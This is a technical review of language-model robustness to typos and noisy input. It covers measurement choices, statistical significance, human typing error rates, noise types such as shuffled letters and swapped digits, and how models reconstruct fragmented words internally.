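Much of the disagreement about model size comes from how researchers measure losses. In Brittlebench, GPT-5 and Llama-3.1-8B both lost 9.32 percentage points to typos, which fits the view that leading models are about as fragile as small ones. Measured as a share of their starting scores, which were 74.0 percent for GPT-5 and 43.5 percent for Llama, GPT-5 lost about an eighth and Llama lost more than a fifth.

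### Three ways to count the same loss

The dense Qwen3 models in Zhuo and colleagues' experiment show how much the choice of measure can matter. The table compares the models' scores on clean problems and on problems with 30 percent of the eligible words garbled. The last column gives the share of wrong answers on garbled problems divided by the share on clean ones.

| Model | Clean → noisy accuracy (%) | Absolute drop (points) | Relative drop (%) | Wrong answers multiplied by |
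|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.0 → 17.2 | 41.8 | 71 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 77.4 → 30.1 | 47.3 | 61 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.9 → 33.1 | 57.8 | 64 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2 → 45.9 | 47.3 | 51 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.7 → 54.0 | 40.7 | 43 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8 → 62.0 | 33.8 | 35 | 9.0 |

Three correctly calculated measures rank the smallest model differently. It loses fewer points than the 1.7-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Of the six models, though, it loses the largest share of its original score. Measured by the growth in wrong answers, it is the most tolerant, and tolerance falls steadily as model size increases.

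The absolute drop in accuracy makes weak models look better than they should, because a model can't lose more points than it has (a floor effect). When Zhuo and colleagues garbled every eligible word, the 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell 58 points to 0.6 percent, and the 32-billion-parameter model's fell 90 points to 5.5 percent. The large model still solved nine times as many problems as the small one.

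The last column has the opposite problem, a ceiling effect. The 32-billion-parameter model gets only 4.2 percent of clean problems wrong. If it got 2.1 percent wrong, its multiplier would double, even if its score on garbled text stayed the same.

A test that is too easy can also exaggerate the advantage of size. The three largest models all score between 93 and 96 percent on clean GSM8K, so their scores don't show how much they differ in ability. A model that is more capable than a problem requires may solve it despite misreading a word. Some of what looks like typo tolerance may therefore be spare ability, which models would have less of on harder questions.

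### Guessing

On a multiple-choice test, part of the score is luck. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest, with a chance g of being right each time. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)g. Solving for k on clean and on noisy text gives the share of the model's knowledge that typos remove:

corrected relative drop = (clean accuracy − noisy accuracy) / (clean accuracy − g)

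The choice of measure changes how two of Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues' results compare. Averaged over six languages on XNLI, accuracy fell from 69.1 to 64.6 percent for the 300-million-parameter mT5 and from 87.3 to 82.9 percent for the 13-billion-parameter one. Both lost about 4.4 points, so size appears to make no difference. Relative to each model's original accuracy, the drops are 6.5 and 5.0 percent. XNLI has three possible answers, so g, the accuracy expected from guessing, is one third. Corrected for guessing, the relative drops are 12.5 and 8.1 percent.

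Correcting for chance has a larger effect on Brittlebench, where random guessing scores roughly 25 percent. After the correction, the relative drop from typos is 18 percent for Qwen3-4B and 13 percent for Qwen3-32B. For Llama 3.1, it is 50 percent at 8 billion parameters and 18 percent at 70 billion.

But the 50 percent is probably too high, because the correction assumes that a model always guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Romanou and colleagues' program accepts only an answer letter inside a special tag. Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7 percent, far below chance, when the prompt included worked examples and was enclosed in quotation marks, so it must often have failed to give an answer the program could read.

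### Testing only what a model already gets right

Another approach is to exclude every question that a model gets wrong on clean text. All models then start at 100 percent, so the absolute and relative drops are the same. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* does this with a task in which the model reads a dictionary definition, such as "a young swan", and has to answer with the word it defines, "cygnet". For each Gemma 2 model, the researchers kept the 5,000 words it was most confident about, then inserted a random letter or digit into an important part of each definition. With one such typo, accuracy fell to 86 percent for the 2-billion-parameter model, 93 percent for the 9-billion model and 95 percent for the 27-billion model.

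Each model was tested on its own set of words. A larger model recognizes more words, so it probably recognizes its best 5,000 more reliably, which would make it look more tolerant of noise.

On multiple-choice tests, this method can also show a loss when typos did no harm. A model that knows half the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest gets 62.5 percent right, and a fifth of those right answers are lucky guesses. If a harmless change to the prompt makes it guess again, three quarters of the lucky answers become wrong, and it loses 15 percent of the selected questions. A model that knows 90 percent of the answers would lose only 2 percent this way. Someone could easily mistake that gap for an effect of model size.

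### How many typos people make

In *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018), 168,960 volunteers each copied 15 English sentences on a computer keyboard. After correcting their own mistakes, they left an average of 1.17 percent of characters wrong, and 90 percent of them left less than 2.66 percent wrong. About 37,000 people who took a similar test on phones left 2.34 percent wrong.

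For comparison with the model studies, the table converts everything to errors per 100 words, assuming five-letter words.

| Source of the typos | Misspelled words per 100 | Single-character errors per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| People typing on computers | 6 | 6 |
| People typing on phones | 11 | 12 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 10% of words | 10 | 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues, lowest rate | up to 10 | 10 |
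| Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues, English XNLI | 14 | 14 |
| Bagla and colleagues, 5% of characters | 23 | 25 |
| Zhuo and colleagues, mildest setting | 24 | 96 |
| Romanou and colleagues, default setting | 50 | 125 |

These figures are rough. The human rows probably overstate the share of misspelled words, because they assume that errors fall independently when they often cluster, and because the typing studies count a swap of two letters as two errors. The row for Zhuo and colleagues assumes that four words in five have the three letters needed to qualify. The Brittlebench row assumes that half the characters change within each selected word.

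The volunteers may also not be typical. They were copying text, most were young, and 72 percent had taken a typing course. People who reread what they write leave fewer errors. An estimated one in eight of the programmers' prompts in *PromptSet* contained a typo.

So a typo rate of 10 percent of words is already a little careless for someone typing on a computer and about normal on a phone. The results that describe ordinary use are those from the lightest settings used by Zhao, Zhu and their colleagues, and perhaps those from the Wikipedia typos used by Aliakbarzadeh's group. These results include evidence for both sides, since the larger Gemma models had smaller losses but keyboard noise lowered GPT-5.4's performance.

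The Qwen3 series and Brittlebench, which each side relies on heavily, are stress tests. *Correcting the Autocorrect* (2020), which describes a typo-correction system, gives an idea of the error rate at which human readers start to fail. With 15 percent of characters wrong, or about 75 errors per 100 words, "coffee k cups" became "cvfffe uk dups", and the paper describes such sentences as very hard even for people to understand. Both stress tests have a higher error rate than that, although they leave half or more of the words intact.

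### When typos seemed to help

Typos can also change a score by changing the form of an answer. In 2026, testers added typos to BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, and gave it to several of Anthropic's Claude models. They raised the typo rate to 16 percent, which misspelled half the words in their sample sentence. At that rate, accuracy dropped by 9 percent for Opus, a large model, and rose by 22 percent for Haiku, a small one.

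Haiku's answers got shorter as the typos increased, which is evidence against the testers' first suspicion that its gain came from putting more effort into harder text. Small models from other developers did not gain from typos, and Haiku itself did worse with them on two other tests, BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA.

Haiku's score rose with more typos because of how the grading program read its answers. Haiku often wrote several blocks of code in one answer, and the program read only the last. As the typos increased, Haiku switched to writing a single block in about 20 percent of cases, so the program read all of its code in those answers. When the testers graded every block, the gain disappeared.

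Changing only the grader raised Haiku's score from 31 to 53 percent, a bigger shift than ordinary typos cause in most studies. Anyone who compared only the original scores of Haiku and Opus would have concluded that Haiku, the smaller model, tolerated noise better.

### How big a difference has to be

Even with a sound grader, a drop measured on a few questions is imprecise. Typos turn some right answers wrong and a few wrong answers right. If these are shares b and c of the n questions, the drop is b − c, and its standard error is

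√[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n]

Suppose 13 percent of answers change from right to wrong and 3 percent from wrong to right, so accuracy drops by 10 percentage points. The table gives the standard error and the differences that would be significant at the 95 percent level.

| | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the drop (points) | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Smallest drop distinguishable from zero (points) | 7.6 | 2.4 |
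| Smallest distinguishable difference between two models' drops (points) | 10.7 | 3.4 |

These standard errors agree with a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. When two models answer the same questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is usually about the same as that of one model's score. For a model that gets 80 percent right, that is 4.0 points on 100 questions and 1.3 on 1,000.

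The last row of the table below matters most for model size, because it covers whether one model's drop is smaller than another's. Some published comparisons meet its threshold by a wide margin, and others don't. The thresholds are approximate because they depend on assumptions about how many answers changed in each direction.

| Comparison | Questions | Difference in drop (points) | Difference needed (points) |
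|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B and 32B, garbled GSM8K | 1,300 | 13.5 | 4 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B, definitions | 4,900 | 7 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B and 27B, definitions | 4,900 | 2 | 1 |
| mT5 300M and 13B, English XNLI | 5,010 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama 8B and 70B, GSM8K with keyboard noise | 100 for the larger model | 17 | 8 to 11 |
| Llama 8B and 70B, BoolQ with keyboard noise | 100 for the larger model | 10 | 8 to 11 |
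| Qwen3-8B and 32B, French tasks | 3,360 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The first five differences all favour the larger model and are larger than chance would explain. The last two are borderline. On a test with only 60 questions, two drops would have to differ by about 14 points to exceed what chance would explain.

Sampling error could also explain the one reversal in the Qwen3 series. The relative drops of the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models differ by 2.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.2 points.

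Brittlebench's intervals for the worst word-level drop overlap almost completely, running from 5.0 to 17.5 points for Qwen3-4B and from 3.2 to 15.6 for Qwen3-32B. They could overlap even if the larger model lost less on every test, because they mostly reflect how much losses vary from one test to another, and both models took the same six tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the differences between models question by question, which would show whether the larger model loses less.

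A model may answer the same question differently when asked again, and Wang found that this usually adds more noise to a comparison of two models than the choice of questions does. On the 164 problems of HumanEval, averaging over repeated runs cuts the smallest detectable difference between two typical models from about 8 points to between 2 and 4. In a typo experiment, drawing new typos for each run would also average out the effect of which letters happened to change.

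### The measure that fits the question

Someone choosing a model for messy text can ignore drops and compare scores on noisy text. By that standard, Qwen3-32B is clearly a better choice than Qwen3-0.6B. But these scores reflect both typo tolerance and general ability, so they can't show whether tolerance itself grows with size.

The relative drop is better suited to comparing strong and weak models, because it can range from 0 to 100 percent for both. It works best on questions with open answers, where guesses are almost never correct, and with a single error in each of 5 to 10 percent of the words, so that the result applies to ordinary typing.

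Comparing models by their drop in score can be misleading when they solve different questions on clean text. A large model's clean score includes hard problems that the small one never solved, and typos may do more harm on those. Researchers can check for this by recalculating the drop on only the questions that every model answers correctly in several clean runs. Each model then starts near 100 percent on the same questions, with few lucky answers among them. These will be the easier questions, so a large model may still benefit from having more ability than they require, but the comparison no longer depends on which questions each model could solve without typos.

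## Which kinds of noise still cause failures in large models

Large models still fail often when one word contains several errors, or when a typo turns one number into another. Keyboard noise does moderate harm, and letter swaps in ordinary words do little. The best models can solve most problems even when nearly every word has its letters shuffled. This ranking is approximate because the tests and typo rates differ between studies.

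### Shuffled letters and lost letters

Zhuo and colleagues made two altered versions of the GSM8K problems. In one they shuffled the letters of every eligible word, and in the other they made all four edits to each of those words. They left numbers written in digits unchanged in both.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Letters shuffled (%) | Four edits per word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode on | 94.4 | 90.4 | 16.0 |
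| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode off | 96.3 | 82.6 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 94.8 | 71.6 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 35.8 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8 | 62.2 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.7 | 26.7 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2 | 14.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.9 | 7.1 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The models differ far more on shuffled letters than on words with four edits each. With shuffled letters, DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode loses only 4 points, while the smallest Qwen3 model solves almost no problems. With four edits per word, every model fails at least five out of six problems.

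Zhuo and colleagues attribute the difference to the information that typos destroy by removing or replacing letters. Shuffling keeps all of a word's letters, so a model can in principle work out the word. When typos turn "world" into "w0adl", for example, only three of its five letters survive, and a three-letter word can be left with only one.

Their tests of single edits fit this explanation. Deletion, which removes a letter, did the most harm to Qwen3-30B-A3B, and insertion, which keeps every original letter, did the least. Even deletion did fairly little harm when each word had only one. The model still solved more than half of the problems with one deletion in every eligible word, which is about 80 words per 100 if four words in five are eligible. Four edits in each of about 24 words per 100 cut its score to 48.2 percent. A similar number of errors therefore did more harm when concentrated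 in fewer words, even though most of the text was then clean.

The explanation also requires that shuffled words are still identifiable. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, checked this in the British National Corpus, a collection of English texts with roughly 100 million words. Only 1.3 percent of its distinct words share all their letters with another word, as "silence" does with "license", but some of them are very common, such as "how" and "who". Multiplying the number of words in this 1.3 percent by their average frequency gives about 36 million occurrences, over a third of the corpus.

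When a word's shuffled letters could spell more than one word, context usually shows which is meant. Sperduti and Moreo hid each of these words and had BERT choose between the candidates, which it did correctly 97 percent of the time. This probably overstates how easy the task is in heavily shuffled text, because the sentences around each hidden word were clean. For pairs such as "with" and "whit", always picking the more common word would also score well. Still, the result supports the claim that shuffling destroys little information.

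Qwen3-8B solved only 14 percent of the problems, even though it had the same shuffled letters as DeepSeek-V3.1. So having the letters explains why large models can recover shuffled words, but not why small models can't.

Invisible characters also cause failures in some large models. Zhuo and colleagues tested them as a way to stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot. With one invisible character inserted after each visible one, DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode scored 88.5 percent and Qwen3-32B scored 53.6. But Qwen3-14B scored 11.7, below the 8-billion-parameter model (18.8) and the 4-billion-parameter model (15.1), and Llama-3.1-70B scored only 10.0. Llama rose to 50.8 when its prompt included an example of removing the noise, so much of its failure came from not handling an unfamiliar pattern. People don't produce this noise by typing, so these uneven results are weak evidence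 about typos.

### Keyboard noise and letter swaps

On the four-test averages from Zhu and colleagues, letter swaps do less harm than keyboard noise to the GPT models, but not to the small open ones. If lost letters caused all the harm, swaps would do less harm to both groups, because a swap keeps both letters and a wrong key replaces one. Separating mathematics from the other tests (BoolQ, PIQA and HellaSwag) shows why the groups differ. The table gives the points lost when 10 percent of the words contain one error each.

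| Model | GSM8K, keyboard noise | GSM8K, letter swaps | Other tests, keyboard noise | Other tests, letter swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four open models (7 to 9 billion) | 12.9 | 24.2 | 13.0 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 18 | 9.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning mode off | 4 | 15 | 11.0 | 1.7 |

Outside mathematics, swaps hurt the small models as much as keyboard noise does but barely affect the GPT models. Shuffling shows the same pattern, where all the letters are present but only the stronger models make good use of them. On the GSM8K math problems, however, swaps do far more harm than keyboard noise in every row.

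The most likely reason is that swaps change numbers. Swapping the digits of 15 gives 51, which is still a valid number but the wrong one. A wrong key can change a number too, but keyboard noise that only replaces letters with other letters would leave digits alone, which would explain its smaller losses.

The size of the gap between swaps and keyboard noise is uncertain. In the main experiment by Zhu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B lost 18 points with keyboard noise and 28 with swaps. In a separate experiment on 500 GSM8K problems at the same typo rate, keyboard noise did more harm, lowering the model's accuracy from 69.4 percent to 64.2, while swaps lowered it only to 68.2. The main experiment is the better guide because it used more problems and three random samples, and because swaps also did more harm than keyboard noise to the GPT models and Llama-3.3-70B.

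Llama-3.3-70B tolerated simulated scanning errors better than swaps. It solved 95 of 100 GSM8K problems on clean text, 93 when 20 percent of the words were altered to imitate mistakes by scanning software, and 79 with swaps in 10 percent of the words.

### One problem, three typos

An invented word problem shows how much depends on where a typo lands:

*A bakery packs 15 rolls in each box. Maria buys 4 boxes and gives 6 rolls to a neighbour. How many rolls does she have left?*

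The answer is 15 × 4 − 6 = 54. If "bakery" becomes "bakrey", the typo doesn't matter, because the answer would be the same for any kind of shop. If "gives" becomes "gievs", a model has to recover the word to know that it should subtract, but the spelling and the rest of the sentence make this easy. If "15" becomes "51", the answer becomes 51 × 4 − 6 = 198, so a model will get the original problem wrong even if it reads the altered text perfectly and makes no arithmetic mistakes.

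Zhu and colleagues tested four small open models on GSM8K problems with swapped letters. Among answers that were right on clean text, 77 percent became wrong when a swap hit a number, compared with 33 percent when none did. Once they accounted for whether a swap hit a number, the share of damaged text no longer predicted failure.

A controlled version of the experiment used problems with an irrelevant sentence added. Swaps in the part needed for the solution lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, while the same amount of swapping in the irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

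A misspelled word usually shows that something is wrong, but an altered number, such as 51, looks normal. When Llama-3.1-8B first rewrote the damaged GSM8K problems, it recovered half of the loss from keyboard noise and none of the loss from swaps, as one would expect if swaps had changed the numbers. The result for Llama-3.3-70B fits this explanation less well, because using it as the rewriter recovered neither loss. Each of these tests used only 100 problems.

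Names can be just as hard to restore. One sentence in Sperduti and Moreo's data describes a racehorse that came second to Royal Cedar. Once its letters are shuffled, "Cedar" could also be restored as "Cader", and the rest of the sentence gives no reason to prefer either. A reader would have to know the horse or guess that the more familiar word is right.

In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues compared typos with missing words on tasks such as sorting medical abstracts by disease. Across 24 combinations of model, task and noise level, typos never cut a score by more than half, while removing words did so in four. This fits the idea that lost information matters most, since a misspelled word keeps some of its letters.

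When Joshi and colleagues looked at individual errors, they found that damage to prepositions hardly mattered, while damage to key medical terms often did. In one case, though, damaging key terms corrected the model's answer. An abstract about gallbladder cancer was labelled "digestive system disease", but the model classified it as a tumour. Typos in "carcinoma" or "cancer" hid the evidence for the tumour label, and the model switched to the expected one.

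This dependence on position helps explain why typos chosen to cause errors are so effective. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, applied the worst-case tests of the BERT era to reasoning problems. Their work is an early source for the view that complex reasoning is especially sensitive to typos. Since then, Zhao and colleagues have found large losses in mathematics from typos not chosen for their effect, and Zhu and colleagues have shown that most of the risk comes from typos in a few words. An attacker can target those words, while an ordinary typist's errors usually fall elsewhere. An attack that is free to change numbers can also change the question, so it doesn't test only tolerance of typos.

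### Mathematics and yes/no questions

Zhao et al. and Zhu et al. both conclude that typos do the most harm in multi-step reasoning. This is to be expected, because a multi-step problem usually gives the model more details to misread. If a model reads each important detail correctly 95 percent of the time and a problem depends on four of them, it will read all four correctly only about 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴).

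But the comparison between tests depends heavily on guessing, which scores about 50 percent on BoolQ and almost zero on GSM8K. The next table averages Zhu and colleagues' results for the four small open models at a typo rate of 10 percent and corrects the relative drops in score for guessing.

| Test | Keyboard noise: points lost | Keyboard noise: corrected relative drop (%) | Letter swaps: points lost | Letter swaps: corrected relative drop (%) |
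|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 16.3 | 55 | 16.2 | 55 |
| HellaSwag | 13.6 | 37 | 14.9 | 41 |
| GSM8K | 12.9 | 19 | 24.2 | 35 |
| BoolQ | 9.2 | 26 | 7.2 | 20 |

After the correction, PIQA is the most fragile test, and GSM8K is the least fragile under keyboard noise. The GPT models also lost the most to keyboard noise on PIQA, where GPT-5.4 dropped 16 points and GPT-4o dropped 14, compared with 4 each on GSM8K.

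Each PIQA question gives two methods for an everyday task, and the model must pick the one that would work. The two often differ by only a word or two, so a typo in one of those words can remove the only clue. Each BoolQ question comes with a passage that may repeat the relevant fact or give helpful context around it. The amount of repetition in a text therefore seems to matter at least as much as the number of reasoning steps.

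Correcting for guessing changes Zhao and colleagues' results in a similar way. As the typo rate rose from 10 to 70 percent, Gemma 3 4B's score fell from 53.8 to 38.8 percent on MGSM, which tests mathematics, and from 55.8 to 43.2 percent on XNLI. The score fell by more points on MGSM, but after the correction, the relative drop was 56 percent on XNLI and 28 percent on MGSM. The mathematics scores probably held up this well partly because MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged.

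Light noise, with typos in 10 percent of the words, hardly changed the Qwen3 models' average score on XNLI. The task may depend on the general meaning of two sentences, which a few misspellings rarely hide.

### Typos in the instructions

Most of these studies put typos in the material, such as a passage or a mathematics problem, and leave the instructions clean. In *How Important is ‘Perfect’ English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026) instead misspelled the requests for a translation and left the language names and the text to be translated intact. They tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 500 passages in each of three language pairs.

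Spelling errors lowered most models' scores mainly because the models added comments, repeated the source text or answered in the wrong language, rather than because their translations got worse. GPT-4o-mini was an exception, since its lower scores more often reflected worse translations. Switching among four correctly spelled requests changed the scores more than most realistic spelling errors did.

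Schmidtová and colleagues also tried requests that people could hardly read. One began "Reaajaky fgo trormm", followed by the names of the two languages. The models sometimes responded with requests for clarification, but they often produced a valid translation. Two language names and a sentence are enough to suggest the task, so the damaged words added little information.

This suggests that a typo in an instruction usually matters less than one in the material, although the study didn't compare the two directly. The difference should disappear when the instruction contains a detail that the model can't infer from the material, such as a summary length mistyped as 51 words instead of 15. Small lapses in following instructions can also cause problems when another program reads the output. If the model adds a friendly sentence before a translation, a person can ignore it, but a program may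 treat it as part of the translation.

### Failures that size can fix

Larger models improve most clearly on shuffled letters. Among the dense Qwen3 models, the score on fully shuffled problems rises with each increase in size, from 0.8 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 62.2 percent at 32 billion. Size also seems to help with swaps in ordinary words, which lower scores outside mathematics by about 13 points for the small open models and about 2 points for the GPT models, though better training may account for some of that difference.

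With keyboard noise, the GPT models lost 9 to 11 points outside mathematics, not much less than the 13 points lost by the small models. This is more puzzling because a person could read most of these words without trouble. "Expkains", an example from Zhu and colleagues, can hardly be anything but "explains". The weakness isn't common to all large models, since Llama-3.3-70B lost only about 1 point on BoolQ with the same noise, compared with 8 for GPT-4o and 11 for GPT-5.4. Each test had 100 questions, so chance could account for part of this gap. The GPT models' losses on keyboard noise are the strongest sign of a failure that better models could still avoid.

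No model can reliably undo a change from 15 to 51 if the number appears only once. If each word has a 10 percent chance of being altered, a problem with two numbers of two or more digits will have at least one of them damaged 19 percent of the time (1 − 0.9²). If such problems were typical of GSM8K, damaged numbers alone could account for GPT-5.4's 15-point loss from swaps. Repeating the experiment with the numbers left intact would show how much of the loss comes from misreading.

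The small models also have avoidable failures. Even when the swaps didn't change any numbers, a third of their correct answers became wrong, and a model that handled the typos better could have still answered many of those problems correctly.

Four edits in every word probably destroy too much for any reader to recover most of the problems, but the exact limit is unknown. Human performance wouldn't establish it, because DeepSeek-V3.1 solved nine in ten of the problems written in Zhuo and colleagues' fully shuffled text, which they describe as almost unreadable to people.

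## What happens to a misspelled word inside small and large models

A typo gives a language model some wrong letters and also makes the tokenizer cut the word into unfamiliar pieces. Researchers can test the effect of the pieces alone by giving a model correctly spelled text cut into unfamiliar pieces. The smallest models do badly even on this, while models with a few billion parameters or more usually do almost as well as they do on normally split text.

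### Right letters in the wrong pieces

Zhuo and colleagues gave models GSM8K problems in which every character was a separate token. "World" became five tokens but was still spelled correctly.

| Model | Accuracy with normal tokens (%) | Accuracy with one character per token (%) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9 | 24.0 | 59 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3 | 58.6 | 31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.9 | 86.4 | 5 |
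| Qwen3-8B | 93.2 | 86.8 | 7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.6 | 91.5 | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6 | 93.0 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8 | 69.6 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 88.3 | 6 |

The smallest model loses more than half its accuracy even though the text contains no spelling mistakes. The larger models' advantage here must therefore come from processing fragments better, or from being less affected by a prompt that is several times longer.

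Milder changes do less harm. When Zhuo and colleagues cut each word at one random point, Qwen3-30B-A3B fell only from 94.1 to 93.5 percent and Llama-3.1-70B from 93.6 to 93.2. *Broken Tokens?* reports that an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters kept 93.4 percent of its performance across 20 benchmarks when the text was cut into tokens at random, and 90.8 percent with one character per token.

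Most of those tests were in English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, split text into tokens at random in 27 languages and found larger losses. On MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test, the relative drop was 21.1 percent for Qwen3-4B, 19.9 percent for Qwen3-8B and 16.2 percent for Qwen3-14B. The three models scored within 2 points of each other with normal tokens, so better mathematics doesn't explain the trend. On MLQA, a multilingual question-answering test, the drop shrank from 14.6 to 12.0 to 10.8 percent as model size increased.

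Ghosh and Jyothi also ran two multiple-choice tests on all three model sizes, but the 4-billion-parameter model often failed to follow the instructions. Its scores rose by more than a quarter when the text was broken up, so they can't serve as a baseline. Breaking up the text lowered scores by about 1.4 percentage points less at 14 billion parameters than at 8 billion.

These gains are modest compared with the differences between model families. Averaged over six tests, Llama-3.1-8B lost 24 percent of its score and Qwen3-8B lost 11 percent. Prompt length doesn't seem to be the main cause of the losses. When Ghosh and Jyothi limited one test to random cuts that gave almost the same number of tokens as usual, most of the loss remained.

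Larger models must also be better at handling wrong or missing letters, not just at reading fragments. Between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the relative drop from single-character tokens shrinks from 59 to 5 percent, but the drop from Zhuo and colleagues' mildest typos shrinks only from 71 to 64 percent. Between 4 and 32 billion, the models have little left to gain in reading fragments, yet the drop from typos shrinks to 35 percent. A model probably needs to be able to read fragments before skill with wrong or missing letters can help it much.

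Wrong letters can also make the fragments more misleading. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted the letter A after every character, Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy fell to 3.2 percent. The model did better with two As after every character, because the tokenizer had often merged a single A with a real letter into one token, which hid the real letter. When the researchers forced every character into its own token, two As no longer did better than one.

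### How the pieces become a word

A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers, often between 20 and 80. In each layer, attention copies information from one token to another, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's representation separately.

Suppose a tokenizer splits "hapyp" into "hap" and "yp". In a decoder, each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the whole word is first available at "yp". Attention has to bring information about "hap" to that position, where the network has to combine it with "yp" into a representation close to that of "happy".

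Several studies have found this process in correctly spelled words that take more than one token. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that the last token of such a word attends more to the word's earlier tokens in the first two layers. After three to five layers, researchers could usually read the full word from the last token's representation, although some words took up to 15 layers and 23 percent never became readable. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes the same two steps, attention followed by the feed-forward network, in twelve models from eight families. It studied only common words that the researchers had split artificially, so it does not show whether models process rare words the same way.

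These studies mostly observe the rebuilt word, but testing whether a model needs it requires interfering with it. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with text split into single characters. They first measured recovery by comparing the representation at every position with the model's vocabulary, and counted a word as recovered if it was among the five closest entries at any position. In the best layer, Gemma 2 9B recovered about 96 percent of the original tokens, Qwen2.5-7B 51 to 55 percent, and Llama 3.2 3B 56 to 71 percent, depending on the test.

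They then removed the component of the representation that pointed towards the recovered word. Accuracy dropped sharply when they did this from the early layers onward, but hardly at all when they started late. In a second experiment, they stopped the characters of a word from attending to one another. This also did the most harm in early layers, and doing it in only the first five layers reduced the number of recovered words. Together, the experiments are good evidence that these models rebuild words early and then rely on the rebuilt words.

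The evidence on size is only correlational. Yang and colleagues compared models within two families on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, again with one character per token. Qwen2.5 lost 24.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 at 3 billion and 2.3 at 7 billion. Gemma 2 lost 33.7 points at 2 billion and 3.5 at 9 billion. In both families, the larger models also recovered more words in their early layers. But the interventions covered only one size from each family, so they don't show that better recovery made the larger models more tolerant.

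The recovery score is a poor predictor of accuracy loss across model families. Qwen2.5-7B recovered fewer words than Llama 3.2 3B, but it lost 2 points on ARC-Easy while Llama lost 36. Either Qwen rebuilds words in a form the score doesn't capture, or it needs fewer rebuilt words to answer correctly.

There is less evidence about words with wrong letters. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that a typo sharply changes the model's representation at the misspelled token, but that the disturbance fades within a few tokens. This is consistent with the model quickly recovering the intended word, but the disturbance could also fade quickly if the model settled on a wrong one.

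Zhuo and colleagues suggest that position encoding helps models handle words with shuffled letters, because it treats neighbouring tokens as close together and so makes their exact order less important. They didn't test this idea, and it can't explain the effect of size, because all the dense Qwen3 models encode position in the same way, yet the larger ones cope far better.

### How much spelling a token holds

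A model can match "hap" and "yp" with "happy" more easily if it has some record of which letters each token contains. It never receives those letters, so it has to learn spelling indirectly during training. Researchers look for this knowledge with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's last letter, from the model's internal representation.

In *What do tokens know about their characters*, Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) used a probe to predict whether a token contained a given letter from the token's embedding, its representation before the first layer. The probe scored 93.7 out of 100 on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, 84.3 on GPT-2 and about 78 on BERT, compared with roughly 50 on random embeddings. They concluded that larger models generally hold more information about spelling. But the models also differ in training text and tokenizer, and the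 probe scored 86.4 on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Kaushal and Mahowald attribute part of the gap between RoBERTa and BERT to the tokenizer.

A newer and more careful comparison, *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026), probed 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that character information grew little with model size. The researchers placed each word in a sentence that contained no question about it, such as 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence.' In every model, the probe could recover the word's first, last and most frequent letters from its own tokens, and about 70 percent of this information was already in the embedding.

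Its accuracy barely depended on model size. The correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count was −0.16 for the first letter, −0.05 for the most frequent letter and 0.47 for the last letter. Even the 0.47 correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.066), though 16 models are too few to rule out a moderate increase with size.

Model size mattered more when the prompt asked for the letter and Acharya and colleagues probed the position where the model was about to answer. The correlation with size rose to 0.73 for the last letter, and the growth came entirely from the later layers. The answer position held less information about the last letter than the word's own tokens did in Qwen3-0.6B, but more in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4.

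Larger models therefore seem to make better use of spelling knowledge without storing much more of it. How this bears on typos is less clear. A model that reads "hapyp" in an email hasn't been asked to spell anything, so it may never produce the late signal that grows with size. In addition, all the probed words were spelled correctly, and a probe can find information that the model doesn't use.

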